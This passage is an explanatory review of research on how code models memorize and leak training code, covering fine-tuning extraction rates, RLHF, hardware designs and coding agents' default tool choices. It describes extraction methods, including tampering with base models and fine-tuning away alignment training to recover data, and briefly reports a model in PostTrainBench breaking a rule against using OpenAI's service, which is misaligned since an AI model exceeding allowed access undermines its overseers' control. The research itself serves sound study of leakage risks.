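Because matches are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate makes many of the judge's flags wrong. Only 89 of the 4,510 functions with a clear result were matches. The judge would correctly flag about 61 of them and wrongly flag about 44 other functions, so roughly two flags in five would be false. The 68% also comes from that one set. On the other sets, Meeus and colleagues report only judges based on Llama 3.3 70B, and the best of these found 26% to 41% of matches. A judge like this can narrow down which functions to run, but a company couldn't rely on it to show that a model produces no matches.

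### Commission rates for three cities

The paper's leading example is a function that calculates a salesperson's commission. The training version has a table with four sales bands for each of three Bulgarian cities: Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. In Varna, the commission is 4.5% on sales up to 500, 7.5% up to 1,000, 10% up to 10,000 and 13% above that. The function loops through the bands until it finds the right one.

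The one-line prompt named the function calculate_commission_rate and its two inputs, a city and a sales volume, but didn't mention Bulgaria. The target model reproduced the training function's three cities, its band limits and its four rates for Varna, but stored the rates in a simpler table and chose between them with a chain of conditions. BLEU was 0.26, far below the threshold for a near copy, and S was 0.8. S was below 1 because of differences such as how the two functions handle an unknown city: the training function raises an error, while the model's version returns zero.

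The reference model, given the same line, invented flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. None of its outputs matched.

Programming skill does not easily explain the target model's answer. A skilled programmer can work out that commission should depend on sales, but not that Varna's second band pays 7.5%. Rates like this are also data carriers, values that no rule would produce, and the model reproduced them inside new code.

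In another example, closer to the files in a training setup, CrystalCoder rebuilt a function that loads six settings from a configuration file into global variables, including fields for an email password and a VPN password. Its version matched the original on every input, with a BLEU score of 0.24, while the reference model's version matched on three of ten inputs. The function contains the field names but not the passwords, though names can also show an outsider how a system is organised.

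### Many versions of the same function

The earlier studies found that models recite text more often when it appears many times in training. Meeus and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in functional memorization, using two kinds of near duplicates in OLMo 3's mid-training data. Textual duplicates share many five-token runs, while semantic duplicates share few but have very similar embeddings. The table gives the average number of each per Python function.

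| What OLMo 3 32B wrote | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim copy | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Same behaviour in different words | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 13.8 |

The functions that the model reproduced in different words had about 83 near-equivalents each, compared with about 14 for the functions it didn't reproduce. In a regression that included the numbers of textual and semantic duplicates, textual duplicates were the main predictor of near-verbatim copying and semantic duplicates were the main predictor of matching behaviour, in all five languages. The commission function fits this pattern, since Meeus and colleagues show three other functions from the training data that have very similar logic but different structures.

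A model may reproduce what code does in different words because it saw the same rule written in many ways during training. The rule is all those versions share, so training would reinforce it more than any one wording. Removing duplicates by comparing text wouldn't prevent this, because the versions are worded differently.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks from the table. Nobody varied the number of duplicates and retrained the model. The middle row also has no reference-model condition, so it includes functions that the reference model could write too. Common functions have many near-equivalents and are easy to predict, and both would raise the 83 even without memorization. On its own, the semantic count separated functionally matched functions from the rest only moderately well, scoring 0.63 to 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

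A related problem occurs in ordinary text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) counted inexact copies of repeated passages in The Pile and found that 10% of the passages repeated 32 times had more than 32 additional inexact copies. Some of the memorization researchers attribute to exact repetition may therefore come from these inexact copies.

For an AI lab, this suggests a risk that a search for duplicate files would miss. Engineers often rewrite a training launch script for a new cluster or model size, and other teams port it to their own tools. After a few years, the repository may hold hundreds of scripts that do nearly the same thing in different words. If the pattern in public code holds, a model trained on that repository could learn what the scripts share, such as the order of the steps, the checks before a run starts, or the way the lab resumes after a crash. It would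 be more likely to learn a 3,000-step warm-up that appears in every version than a learning rate that somebody tuned for one run.

This is an inference about code that the experiment excluded. Meeus and colleagues told the filtering model to reject standard functions for training machine-learning models, including data loading and training loops. This was reasonable because most such code in public repositories is generic, but it means the study doesn't measure how often a model rebuilds a training script.

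### Memory or skill

The reference models were imperfect, which made some rates too high and others too low. OLMo 3's reference model had already seen the Stack-Edu functions in pretraining, and StarCoder's had already seen its Python data. The rates for these sets are too low because the test measures only what the target model gained from seeing the code again and leaves out anything the reference model had already memorized. CraneCode comes closest to a fair comparison between a model that saw the code and one that didn't, and its rate was 1.0%.

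The other error makes the rates too high, because mid-training also made OLMo 3 a better programmer. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the target model solved 84 and the reference model 61. Some functions must have counted as "memorized" only because the target model could now write them correctly.

One of the paper's Go examples, a function that limits how many requests a program accepts, shows how this could happen. It uses a well-known method in which an allowance refills over time. The target model got it right. The reference model used the same variables and lock but reversed the central comparison, and it matched on none of the inputs. The target model may have memorized the training function, or it may just be better at programming. The result counts as functional memorization either way. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they don't report how many of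 their cases depend on arbitrary values, like the commission rates, and how many on logic that a stronger model could work out without having seen the code.

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues) offers a better comparison, between paired models that differ only in some text, such as book passages and biographies, inserted into the training data of one of them. Two such models would have nearly equal skill, but HUBBLE's were trained on English text, and the insertions weren't private code. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memorize or Generalize?* that similarity alone doesn't distinguish harmless reuse of common code from harmful recall, and that a test should also check whether a model still answers correctly when the meaning of the task changes. If the prompt changed the rules, a model that has memorized the Varna rates might keep producing them, while a skilled model would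 follow the new rules.

### Public puzzles and a borrowed signature

Everything in the experiment came from open training data, so "private" here describes functions that a filtering model predicted an owner would want to protect. Its predictions were sometimes poor. One of the paper's examples is a function that issues speeding tickets, with limits at 60 and 80 that rise by 5 on the driver's birthday. Those are the rules of CodingBat's *caught_speeding*, a free exercise for beginners.

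Another example is a Java function that decides whether a cinema clerk can give everyone in a queue the right change for a 25-dollar ticket. The filtering model rated its sensitivity at 6 out of 10, although its instructions told it to reject programming puzzles. The function solves Codewars' *Vasya*, and BJTU ICPC's *Cinema Line* is the same problem in rubles. The commission table may also be an exercise, since it would be strange for one firm's confidential rates to have several near-equivalents in public code.

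The basic finding still holds, because a model that can rebuild the logic of a public exercise can presumably rebuild private logic it saw equally often. But solutions to a popular puzzle appear all over the internet, while a company's pricing rule may exist in only one file, so reproduction rates are probably higher for public exercises than for private code.

The prompts also helped the models. The cinema prompt contained the class name Line and the method name Tickets. *Codewars 문제풀기 (04/26)*, by jinhoooooou, uses the same two names in notes on the Java version of the exercise. A model that has seen the exercise could recognise it from those names alone. Every prompt in the experiment contained the original signature, and most also had room for some of the original code that came before it.

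An outsider would have to supply that cue. Sometimes that would be easy, since anyone who needs a commission calculator might write a line very like the one that led the model to reproduce the Bulgarian rates. A signature full of a lab's internal names is much harder to write by chance. The engineer with the email classifier writes no signature, only a request in English to a model further trained to follow instructions. Meeus and colleagues tested models that continue code, and they leave how to prompt instruction-following models to later work.

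## What fine-tuning on a private codebase leaves extractable

Meeus and colleagues point out that most research on memorization concerns pretraining. The model in the invented case, however, learned the lab's code during fine-tuning. A fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining set, the model often goes through it several times, and it may be among the last data the model learns from. Each of these differences could make the code easier to extract.

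The most detailed measurements for code are in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, by Fabio Salerno, Ali Al-Kaswan and Maliheh Izadi of Delft University of Technology. They fine-tuned StarCoder2, an open family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning on 20,000 Java files

Salerno and colleagues needed code that StarCoder2 had not been trained on. StarCoder2's developers had excluded repositories with strong copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. The team therefore took 20,000 Java files from a collection of such repositories. The collection's creators had also removed near-copies of code in StarCoder2's training set. Although the files were public, they resembled a company's private code in that the models had not been trained on them.

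Each model trained on the files for three epochs, or full passes. Error on held-back files did not rise, so by the usual test the models were not overfitting. A company that checked only for overfitting would have had no warning of the results that follow.

Salerno and colleagues grouped 300-token passages by how often they occurred in the fine-tuning files and tested 1,000 from each group. In the main test, a model received a 100-token prefix and had to reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly, under greedy decoding. The reference models were the same models before fine-tuning, given the same test. The table shows the rate of exact reproduction before and after fine-tuning.

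| Occurrences in the files | 3B model | 7B model | 15B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.4% → 4.9% | 1.9% → 6.1% | 2.3% → 7.5% |
| Twice | 6.5% → 23.7% | 5.7% → 23.8% | 7.5% → 35.2% |
| Three times | 12.2% → 45.1% | 10.2% → 45.0% | 12.7% → 54.4% |
| More than three times | 26.3% → 63.1% | 24.9% → 57.8% | 30.0% → 60.9% |

For the 15B model, fine-tuning added 5 percentage points for passages that occurred once in the files, 28 points for those that occurred twice and 42 points for those that occurred three times. A second copy therefore increased the gain about fivefold. Because training ran for three epochs, the model trained three times even on passages with a single copy.

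Each group in the table has 1,000 passages, however common the group is in the files, so the table doesn't give a rate for a whole codebase. If most passages in a codebase occur only once, the first row is the best guide to a typical passage. The lower rows are a better guide to settings and launch code that engineers copy from one experiment to the next.

As with functional memorization, some of the increase may come from the models getting better at programming. Salerno and colleagues did not test similar Java files kept out of the fine-tuning, which would have shown how much. But better programming is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The untuned scores show that repeated passages are easier to predict, yet the untuned 15B model reproduced only 12.7% of the passages that occurred three times.

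Exact matching also misses some of what the models learned. For passages that occurred once, the 15B model's average BLEU score rose from 0.365 to 0.475, so its output became more similar to the files even where it didn't reproduce them exactly, though part of that increase could come from learned style.

A longer prefix made extraction easier. Among passages that occurred more than three times, the fine-tuned 15B model completed 61% when given 100 tokens and 89% when given 250. Training for fewer epochs would not have reduced extraction much in this group, since the model already completed 55% after the first epoch.

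### Do smaller models memorize more?

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable to extraction of their fine-tuning data and advise companies to prefer larger ones. This would reverse the usual pattern, in which larger models reproduce more of their training data. It would also matter in practice, because small models are the cheapest to fine-tune.

The conclusion depends on the last row of the table, where fine-tuning added 36.8 points for the 3B model, 32.9 for the 7B and 30.9 for the 15B. In every other row, the gain rose with model size. For passages that occurred twice, for example, it was 17.2 points for the smallest model and 27.7 for the largest.

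The pattern is fragile even for the most repeated passages. The 15B model had gained the most after one epoch, and the 3B model overtook it only in the second. The 3B model's final rate of 63.1% exceeds the 15B model's 60.9% by 22 passages in 1,000. With a 250-token prefix, the 15B model reproduces more passages than the 3B model, 88.8% against 81.5%. The 3B model still gained slightly more at that length, but the 15B model started from a higher baseline and had less room to improve.

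The larger model leaked more of the code that occurs only once or twice, so a company choosing a model on this evidence shouldn't expect a smaller one to leak more.

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, a study mainly about differential privacy as a defence, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six code models, two sizes from each of three families, on 25 recent Python repositories. They prompted the models with 50-token prefixes, sampled five completions per prefix and ignored anything the untuned model could already reproduce. They found the usual pattern of more memorization in larger models and for more frequent snippets.

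Catal and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, leaves the original ones unchanged, and needs less compute than full fine-tuning. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA memorize significantly less than fully fine-tuned ones, and that model size and duplication do not have their usual effects under LoRA. The two studies' findings on those effects conflict, and neither paper resolves the conflict. But the training method evidently affects memorization, and Salerno and colleagues don't mention using LoRA, so the Java rates may be too high for a company that does.

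### Licences, values and logic

To see what kind of content the models reproduced, Salerno and colleagues sorted the passages that occurred three times, using the categories from Al-Kaswan's earlier study. They kept the 917 passages that both reviewers agreed on. The table leaves out test code, which had only two passages, and its percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Content | Passages | Fine-tuned 3B | Fine-tuned 15B |
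|---|---|---|---|
| Licence text | 284 | 185 (65%) | 195 (69%) |
| Data carriers | 117 | 54 (46%) | 64 (55%) |
| Documentation | 291 | 104 (36%) | 137 (47%) |
| Code logic | 223 | 56 (25%) | 88 (39%) |

Licences raise the overall rate, and the models could already complete many of them before fine-tuning. The 3B model initially completed 120 of the 917 passages, and 107 of those were licences. Of the 633 other passages, it completed 13 (2%) before fine-tuning and 215 (34%) after, so nearly all the non-licence passages it reproduced became extractable only through fine-tuning.

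Fine-tuned models reproduce data carriers more often than logic, as pretrained models did in the earlier study. This comparison is fairer because every passage occurred exactly three times in the fine-tuning files. If the pattern held for a lab's repositories, a configuration block copied into three folders would be easier to extract than an algorithm copied the same number of times.

Catal and colleagues also found that licences were by far the most memorized content, and that import lines were the most memorized kind of code statement. The finding about imports applies directly to the invented case, in which the giveaway is a private import. An import line that opens hundreds of files in a lab's codebase is short and frequent, and both traits seem to favour memorization.

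They also found that simple, repetitive snippets, which compress well, were more likely to be memorized than dense ones. This result is less worrying for a lab. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had suggested that models memorize dictionaries because dictionaries are dense and hard to generalise. Both claims could be right if the memorized dictionaries are mostly repetitive tables. An unusual learning-rate schedule that appears in one file would be among the harder things to extract, because it is neither repetitive nor frequent.

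### Hardware designs that were really private

Those experiments used public Java and Python files. In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) at New York University used their own code, 703 hardware modules from projects that had produced several manufactured chips. The modules were written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and about a third were cryptographic accelerators. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on these modules and a public set of Verilog examples.

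Wang and colleagues tried 27 settings, combining one to three epochs, three learning rates and three temperatures (which control how random a model's output is). The prompts asked for a module instead of giving the first lines of its code, so they were closer to normal use than those in the Java test. But they were the exact instructions from the training data, including the module's name, its ports (input and output signals) and high-level comments. The team chose these prompts as a worst case, since an outsider would rarely know the name and port list of a private module.

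A commercial tool then compared each generated design with the original by formal equivalence checking, which uses mathematical proof to determine whether two circuits behave the same. Each design's score is the share of checked points that match the original. The average score over all modules ranged from 18.32% to 46.53% across the settings, with a mean of 32.16%.

A model could score a mean of 32% by matching about a third of the points in every module without reproducing any module completely, so the mean does not show that a third of the designs leaked. The paper's list of findings suggests otherwise when it describes the highest score as the share of generated designs that were similar to the originals.

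The highest score is also hard to explain as memorization. It came from a single epoch at the lowest learning rate and the highest temperature, where a model should recall its training data least reliably. Wang and colleagues call it an outlier. They also compared the structure of the code, counting a design as leaked if its similarity score passed a fixed threshold. By that measure, only about 14% of designs leaked in the same setting. That rate peaked at about 38% after three epochs, in the setting that also produced the best Verilog.

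Neither leakage score has a baseline, because Wang and colleagues report them only for models trained on the private modules. However, they also tested the quality of models trained only on the public examples, and those results give a rough substitute. A generated design passed the quality test if it was at least 80% equivalent to the private original. The prompts were GPT-4o summaries that kept the names of modules and ports.

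In the best setting, the model trained on the private modules passed on 15.6% of single attempts, compared with about 10.8% for the model not trained on them. Within ten attempts, the rates were 40% and about 29%. Across all 27 settings, the average gain was 1.4 points for one attempt and 5.4 for ten. Most of the close matches would therefore have appeared without training on private designs. Wang and colleagues expected a modest gap because most of the components follow earlier published work to some degree.

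*VeriLeaky* is good evidence that a model fine-tuned on private designs can return something close to them when a user asks for a module. In the paper's leading example, the model wrote a multiplier that closely resembled a private one in both syntax and function, although the prompt did not ask for the proprietary design. But the 32.16% is not a leakage rate, because a model that had never seen the designs would probably reach much of that figure too. The quality scores were also notably lower when the prompts were written by people, who gave less detail than GPT-4o did. This suggests that the results depend heavily on how much detail the prompt gives about the design.

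### What later training hides

A developer may train a model on private code and then continue training it on other data. GitHub, for instance, used internal code in mid-training, then trained the model in two more stages. Salerno and colleagues measured the effect of later training by testing StarCoder2 on its pretraining data before and after fine-tuning it. They used 1,000 Java passages that each had more than three copies in the pretraining data and did not appear in the fine-tuning files.

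With 100-token prefixes, the share of samples that the 15B model could reproduce fell from 45.5% to 15.5%, with almost all of the fall in the first epoch. That is a drop of 30 percentage points, or about two thirds. The paper understates this as about 30% of the previously extractable samples.

Licences showed the largest drop, with the 15B model reproducing 94 of them before fine-tuning and 15 after. The number of data carriers it reproduced fell by about two thirds (from 133 to 47), a larger drop than for code logic, which fell by a little over half (from 136 to 62). Salerno and colleagues nevertheless consider data carriers the least affected content, and the fine-tuned model did still reproduce them at the highest rate, 29% of the passages tested. The other two models show the same pattern.

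A passage that a model no longer reproduces may still be in the weights. The 7B model's rate fell from 39.5% to 1.5% after one epoch of fine-tuning, then rose to 11.6% by the end of the third. The Java files used for fine-tuning didn't contain those passages, so the model must have kept some of the information throughout. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the first epoch was a period of adjustment to new data.

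Someone can also reverse the effect on purpose. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface to weaken its alignment training, then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from it. The articles came from the model's earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data. Someone who stole a lab's model weights could do the same, and so could a customer if the lab sold fine-tuning as a service.

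In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tampered with base models before fine-tuning, then recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word. They recovered far fewer from the same models without tampering. The questions were text, not code, but the result also suggests that a fine-tuned model can store more of its training data than ordinary prompts reveal.

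### Private code in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, uses a second model to score the answers. This reward model learns from people's judgements of which answers are good. Private code can enter training through the earlier fine-tuning, the examples that train the reward model, or the prompts used during reinforcement learning.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested each route, mainly on Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They had a larger Gemini model write 6,554 Python programs, mostly for encryption tasks, to stand in for sensitive code. They planted invented file paths containing a person's name and a project in some programs. An example counted as memorized if the model's completion nearly matched the original and a reference model failed to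 produce it.

The table compares three uses of the same data. The first two rows are for Gemini Nano-1 and the third is for two models from Gemma, Google's open family, so the third row's rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Use of the private examples | Lines of code memorized | Planted file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
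| Direct preference learning | 18.2% and 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model was trained on the private lines, but it outputs only a score for each answer. A score carries very little information about the text, so the final model had almost nothing to copy. Direct preference learning instead skips the reward model and trains the code model on the preferred and rejected examples themselves. Pappu and colleagues tested one such method, Identity Preference Optimization, and found that the model memorized about as many lines as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

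Reinforcement learning did not remove everything the model had memorized earlier. Of 319 examples that Gemini Nano-1 had memorized in fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained afterwards, slightly short of the majority stated in the paper's abstract. How many of the planted paths the model still reproduced depended on a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. It reproduced 54.8% of the paths before reinforcement learning, the same share afterwards under the strongest penalty, and only 12.6% under the weakest.

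The weak penalty leaves the model freer to memorize the prompts it trains on, but it had memorized fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 epochs. With larger models and other datasets, the rate stayed below 1%.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, reproduced some questions from its reinforcement-learning data word for word. Its developers had used that data to train it on mathematics. Barbero and colleagues gave the model only the opening of its chat template, the fixed markers that surround each message in a conversation, and collected 100,000 outputs. The model typically wrote a question, worked through it and gave an answer.

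The researchers also measured how likely the model was to generate its training questions before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more likely, and some went from appearing about once in 100 billion attempts to about once in 100,000. This surprised the researchers because the training rewards good answers and does not directly teach the model to repeat the questions.

The two studies suggest different levels of risk, but their measurements are compatible. Pappu and colleagues report a rate of copying, while Barbero and colleagues mainly show that copying happens. Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set had 142,770 questions, so a rate of 0.5% would mean about 700 copied questions. The rise in probability is harder to reconcile with a low risk, although part of it may come from the model learning how such questions are usually worded.

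They also disagree about what should count as a copy. Barbero and colleagues argue for comparing meaning instead of exact text, and estimate that text matching undercounts extraction by at least a factor of ten. They based that estimate on a different model, OLMo 2, and its supervised fine-tuning data. One output they count as a match is an arithmetic question with four of its five answer options changed. Comparing meaning is sensible for training questions, since a paraphrase is as useful as the original, but it would be a poor standard for a configuration file, where the changed numbers might be the secret.

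The two methods also require different access. The chat-template method requires control over the markers, which people running an open or stolen model have but customers of a closed model normally don't. Pappu and colleagues' test requires the private text, because they gave the model half of a training prompt and checked whether it produced the rest.

A lab's risk therefore depends on how its code enters this stage. If the lab uses its engineers' private tests only to score answers, little of the tests' text should reach the model. Files placed in the prompts carry more risk, and code that the model trains on as a correct answer carries the most. The risk from Meta's plan to post-train a model on its engineers' corrections could fall anywhere in that range, because the report of the memo doesn't specify the training method.

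## Default choices of libraries, languages and settings

A model's default choices can reflect its training code even when it reproduces none of that code. A default choice is the library, language, setting or structure the model picks when the task leaves the decision open. For example, if an engineer asks for a script that sorts customer emails and doesn't name a library, the model has to choose one.

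A default has no single source in the training data, whereas memorized output comes from a particular passage that a tester can search for. When a model starts a data script with "import pandas as pd", the line matches a huge number of public files, and removing any one of them from the training data would change nothing. The model has learned something closer to the proportion of files that use each option, so a tester has to make the same request many times and count the answers. Researchers often call the result a preference or a bias, meaning only that the model picks one option more often than the others.

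### How a proportion becomes a habit

Suppose 70% of the training files that begin in a certain way import library A, and 30% import library B. Training pushes the model toward giving A a probability of about 70%. How often A appears in the answers also depends on the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which makes A's share

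0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T)).

If 70% of the relevant training files used library A and 30% used library B, a model that has learned those proportions will import A 70% of the time at T = 1, about 80% of the time at T = 0.6, and every time under greedy decoding.

### Eight models, the same three libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured the default choices of eight models from six developers, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the percentages describe an older generation.

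The library test used 525 Python tasks from a public benchmark. No task description named an external library from that task's reference solution. Each model answered every task three times, with an instruction to use at least one external library. For all eight models, the three most used libraries were NumPy for numerical arrays, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts.

Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, which Twist and colleagues find surprising, but the reference solutions used only 34, so the choice of tasks may explain most of the narrow range. The overuse of NumPy is better evidence of a default choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported it in 340 tasks, and in 152 of those (45%) the reference solution didn't use it, though that doesn't necessarily make the model's solution worse. The instruction to use a library may also have encouraged extra imports, but the pattern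 was similar when the researchers varied how strict the instruction was.

They also asked each model 100 times for the starting code of five Python projects. For a web scraper, every answer from every model used BeautifulSoup and Requests. For a web server, 88% of answers used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a 2018 library whose popularity on GitHub was growing much faster. As the formula above would predict, the open models, which ran at default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, varied their libraries less than the commercial models, which ran at 1.0.

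### Python where it fits poorly

When benchmark tasks didn't specify a language, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of them. Twist and colleagues then tested eight models on five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, including a low-latency trading platform and a web server for many simultaneous requests. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. The paper's abstract reports this as 58%, which is a share of the combinations rather than of all answers. JavaScript was the most used in eight combinations, and no model used Rust.

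Seven of the eight models wrote mostly Python for the trading platform, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Java in 63% of its answers. Some programmers would defend the choice of Python, since the prompt asked only for "initial code" and a quick Python prototype can be a sensible start.

The models' own advice makes that defence harder to accept. When the researchers asked them to rank the best languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of 40 combinations. For libraries, a model's ranking agreed with its actual use to a statistically significant degree in only 9 of 40 cases.

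Asking a model what it would use is therefore a poor way to learn its defaults. This fits the earlier point that answering questions about code and writing code are different tasks.

### Cloud providers and outdated calls

Some defaults determine which company gets the user's business. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) counts how often the Python code in 20,026 answers from seven models calls each provider's services. It measures concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if the code uses all providers equally and approaches 1 if it uses only one. Speech recognition was the most concentrated task, with an average index of 0.91 and more than 78% of the code using Google's services.

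Other defaults are out of date. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), every model tested on code completion sometimes suggested deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against using, often because they plan to remove them. How often this happened depended partly on the surrounding code and partly on how the library had changed. Models probably suggest these functions because old files stay in the training data long after the library changes. Today's coding agents can run their code and read the warnings, so the 2024 result may overstate the current problem.

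### What coding agents install

A coding agent can install a library, configure it and commit the result without the user comparing alternatives. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests such as "add user authentication" in four new projects. They named no tools in the requests and ran each one three times with each of three models. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear main pick. GitHub Actions made up 94% of the picks for automated testing and deployment, and Stripe made up 91% of those for payments. In 12% of all picks, the agent wrote its own code instead of using an outside product.

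The study comes from Amplifying, a firm that sells private benchmarks to makers of developer tools, and Claude Code extracted the picks from its own answers. An independent replication would be useful.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports results for the same requests with two later models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The table shows how often each model wrote its own code, overall and for caching (storing results for reuse).

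| Model | Training data ends | Own code, all categories | Own code, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

A later training cutoff can't explain the clearest example of newer models picking newer tools in Ong and Vikati's earlier study. For the library a JavaScript project uses to access its database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 picked the newer Drizzle every time. Ong and Vikati suggested, as one explanation, that newer models have more recent training data, but the training data of both models ends in August 2025. The mix of data or the later stages of training could explain the difference. Each percentage is also based on only about 15 picks.

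An agent's default matters most in an empty project, because existing code usually overrides it. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI by asking them to add a feature to a small web program. Each of the six versions of the task required a choice between two equally correct options, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. Without examples, all four models shared a default in each version. When the existing files consistently did the opposite, the models followed the files in 359 of 360 trials.

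The prompt told the models to follow the conventions of the existing code, which makes that result less striking. But three examples led to 96% adoption when they were in files for the same part of the program, and to only 4% when they were in files for a neighbouring part.

In established projects, many changes don't involve choosing a library. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to 1,832 repositories, and only 29.5% of the changes imported any library. But when an engineer asks for an email classifier from scratch, the project has no existing choices to override the model's defaults.

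### Machine-learning code

Of the five Python projects in the study by Twist and colleagues, the neural network most closely matches the engineer's request, since it calls for a script that trains a model. Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 Coder and DeepSeek-LLM each used Google's TensorFlow in all 100 answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch in all 100. PyTorch originated at Meta, which also makes Llama, so a model doesn't necessarily default to its own developer's framework.

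The benchmark *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small base model, one GPU and ten hours to improve the model's score on a given test, using any training method. All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning with public tools from Hugging Face. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after supervised fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Both ran inside Claude Code, so the difference probably comes from the models rather than the tool.

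Many of the models came from companies that have their own training code, yet the scripts the models wrote used public tools. This is only weak evidence against the hypothetical private import, because the analysis classified training methods and did not search for private names. An agent that runs its own script would also soon remove an import that fails.

In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,338 runs of the benchmark and found that the first training method used depended more on the agent than on the task. They could identify that method in 814 runs. Claude Code started with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, in 166 of 231 runs (72%). OpenAI's Codex started with LoRA or a similar low-cost method in 274 of 306 (90%). Claude Code started with full fine-tuning in a larger share of runs than Codex for every combination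 of the seven tests and four base models.

The agents also rarely changed their approach between attempts. Lim and colleagues compared 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts, and the agent changed the algorithm, the data source or the training stages in only 74 of them (2.1%). On a hard mathematics test, the agents kept repeating an approach that left scores close to zero.

*Agentic Optimization* (2026) describes a similar habit in engineering design, where agents choose an algorithm to search for good designs. Claude started with NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary algorithm, in every run on all four benchmarks, and Gemini did so in nearly every run on three of them. The paper attributes this to NSGA-II's dominance of the published literature, and it identifies the starting algorithm as the difference between the weaker agents and the others.

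For a lab worried about exposing its training setup, numerical settings would matter more than methods, because full fine-tuning and LoRA are both public techniques, whereas a consistent and unusual learning rate might be distinctive. Published counts of the learning rates, optimizers or model names that agents choose by default are hard to find. Lim and colleagues treat the learning rate as a detail of execution, so their strategy figures don't show which learning rates the agents start with.

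An anecdote from one *PostTrainBench* run concerns model names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule against using OpenAI's service to generate training data, and it called GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024. An outdated default could explain that choice, but so could the model's low price.

### Why models choose what they choose

Popularity in the training data could explain some of these defaults, such as the three libraries that eight models had in common and the constant use of NSGA-II, but it doesn't explain all of them. Twist and colleagues point out that Python only recently became the leading language on GitHub, so an even sample of GitHub should produce a more balanced mix of languages than the models do. They suspect that model developers favour Python when they select training data or in later training. If the models simply followed file counts, they should also often choose Redux,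 a long-established library for web interfaces. In the first Amplifying study, Claude Code mentioned Redux 23 times but never made it the main pick.

Quality is harder to rule out, because the best-known libraries are often well documented and reliable. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate quality from frequency. Some of Claude Code's choices also had sensible reasons. For example, Fable 5 wrote its own cache for a single-process program, with the explanation that a separate caching service was unnecessary and the user could add one later.

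An experiment by Lim and colleagues separates, in one setting, whether an agent can use a method from whether it chooses to. They split a run partway through into two copies with the same remaining budget. In one copy the agent continued without intervention, and in the other it received a single instruction to change its method. The second copy did better on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points, so the agent could carry out the better method but hadn't chosen it. In related runs, a second agent reviewed the work and made suggestions. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions that kept its method and none of the 21 that would have changed it.

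Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning could also create defaults. For example, rewarding code that runs in a test environment might discourage a model from using any tool that needs an account. This is speculation, but it fits a case in which Fable 5 built its own login system instead of using an outside service, explaining that the service needed an account and keys that only the user could create.

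Amplifying also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month. On 248 requests, the two models agreed 95% of the time on whether to use an outside product but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. Models with the same cutoff date can still have different training data, so this result isn't enough to support Amplifying's conclusion that training data doesn't determine the choice of brand.

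A developer could also deliberately steer a model toward particular products. *The Invisible Hand* looks at 15 tasks for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a service. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google's services to Amazon's, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did too, so this preference can arise without steering.

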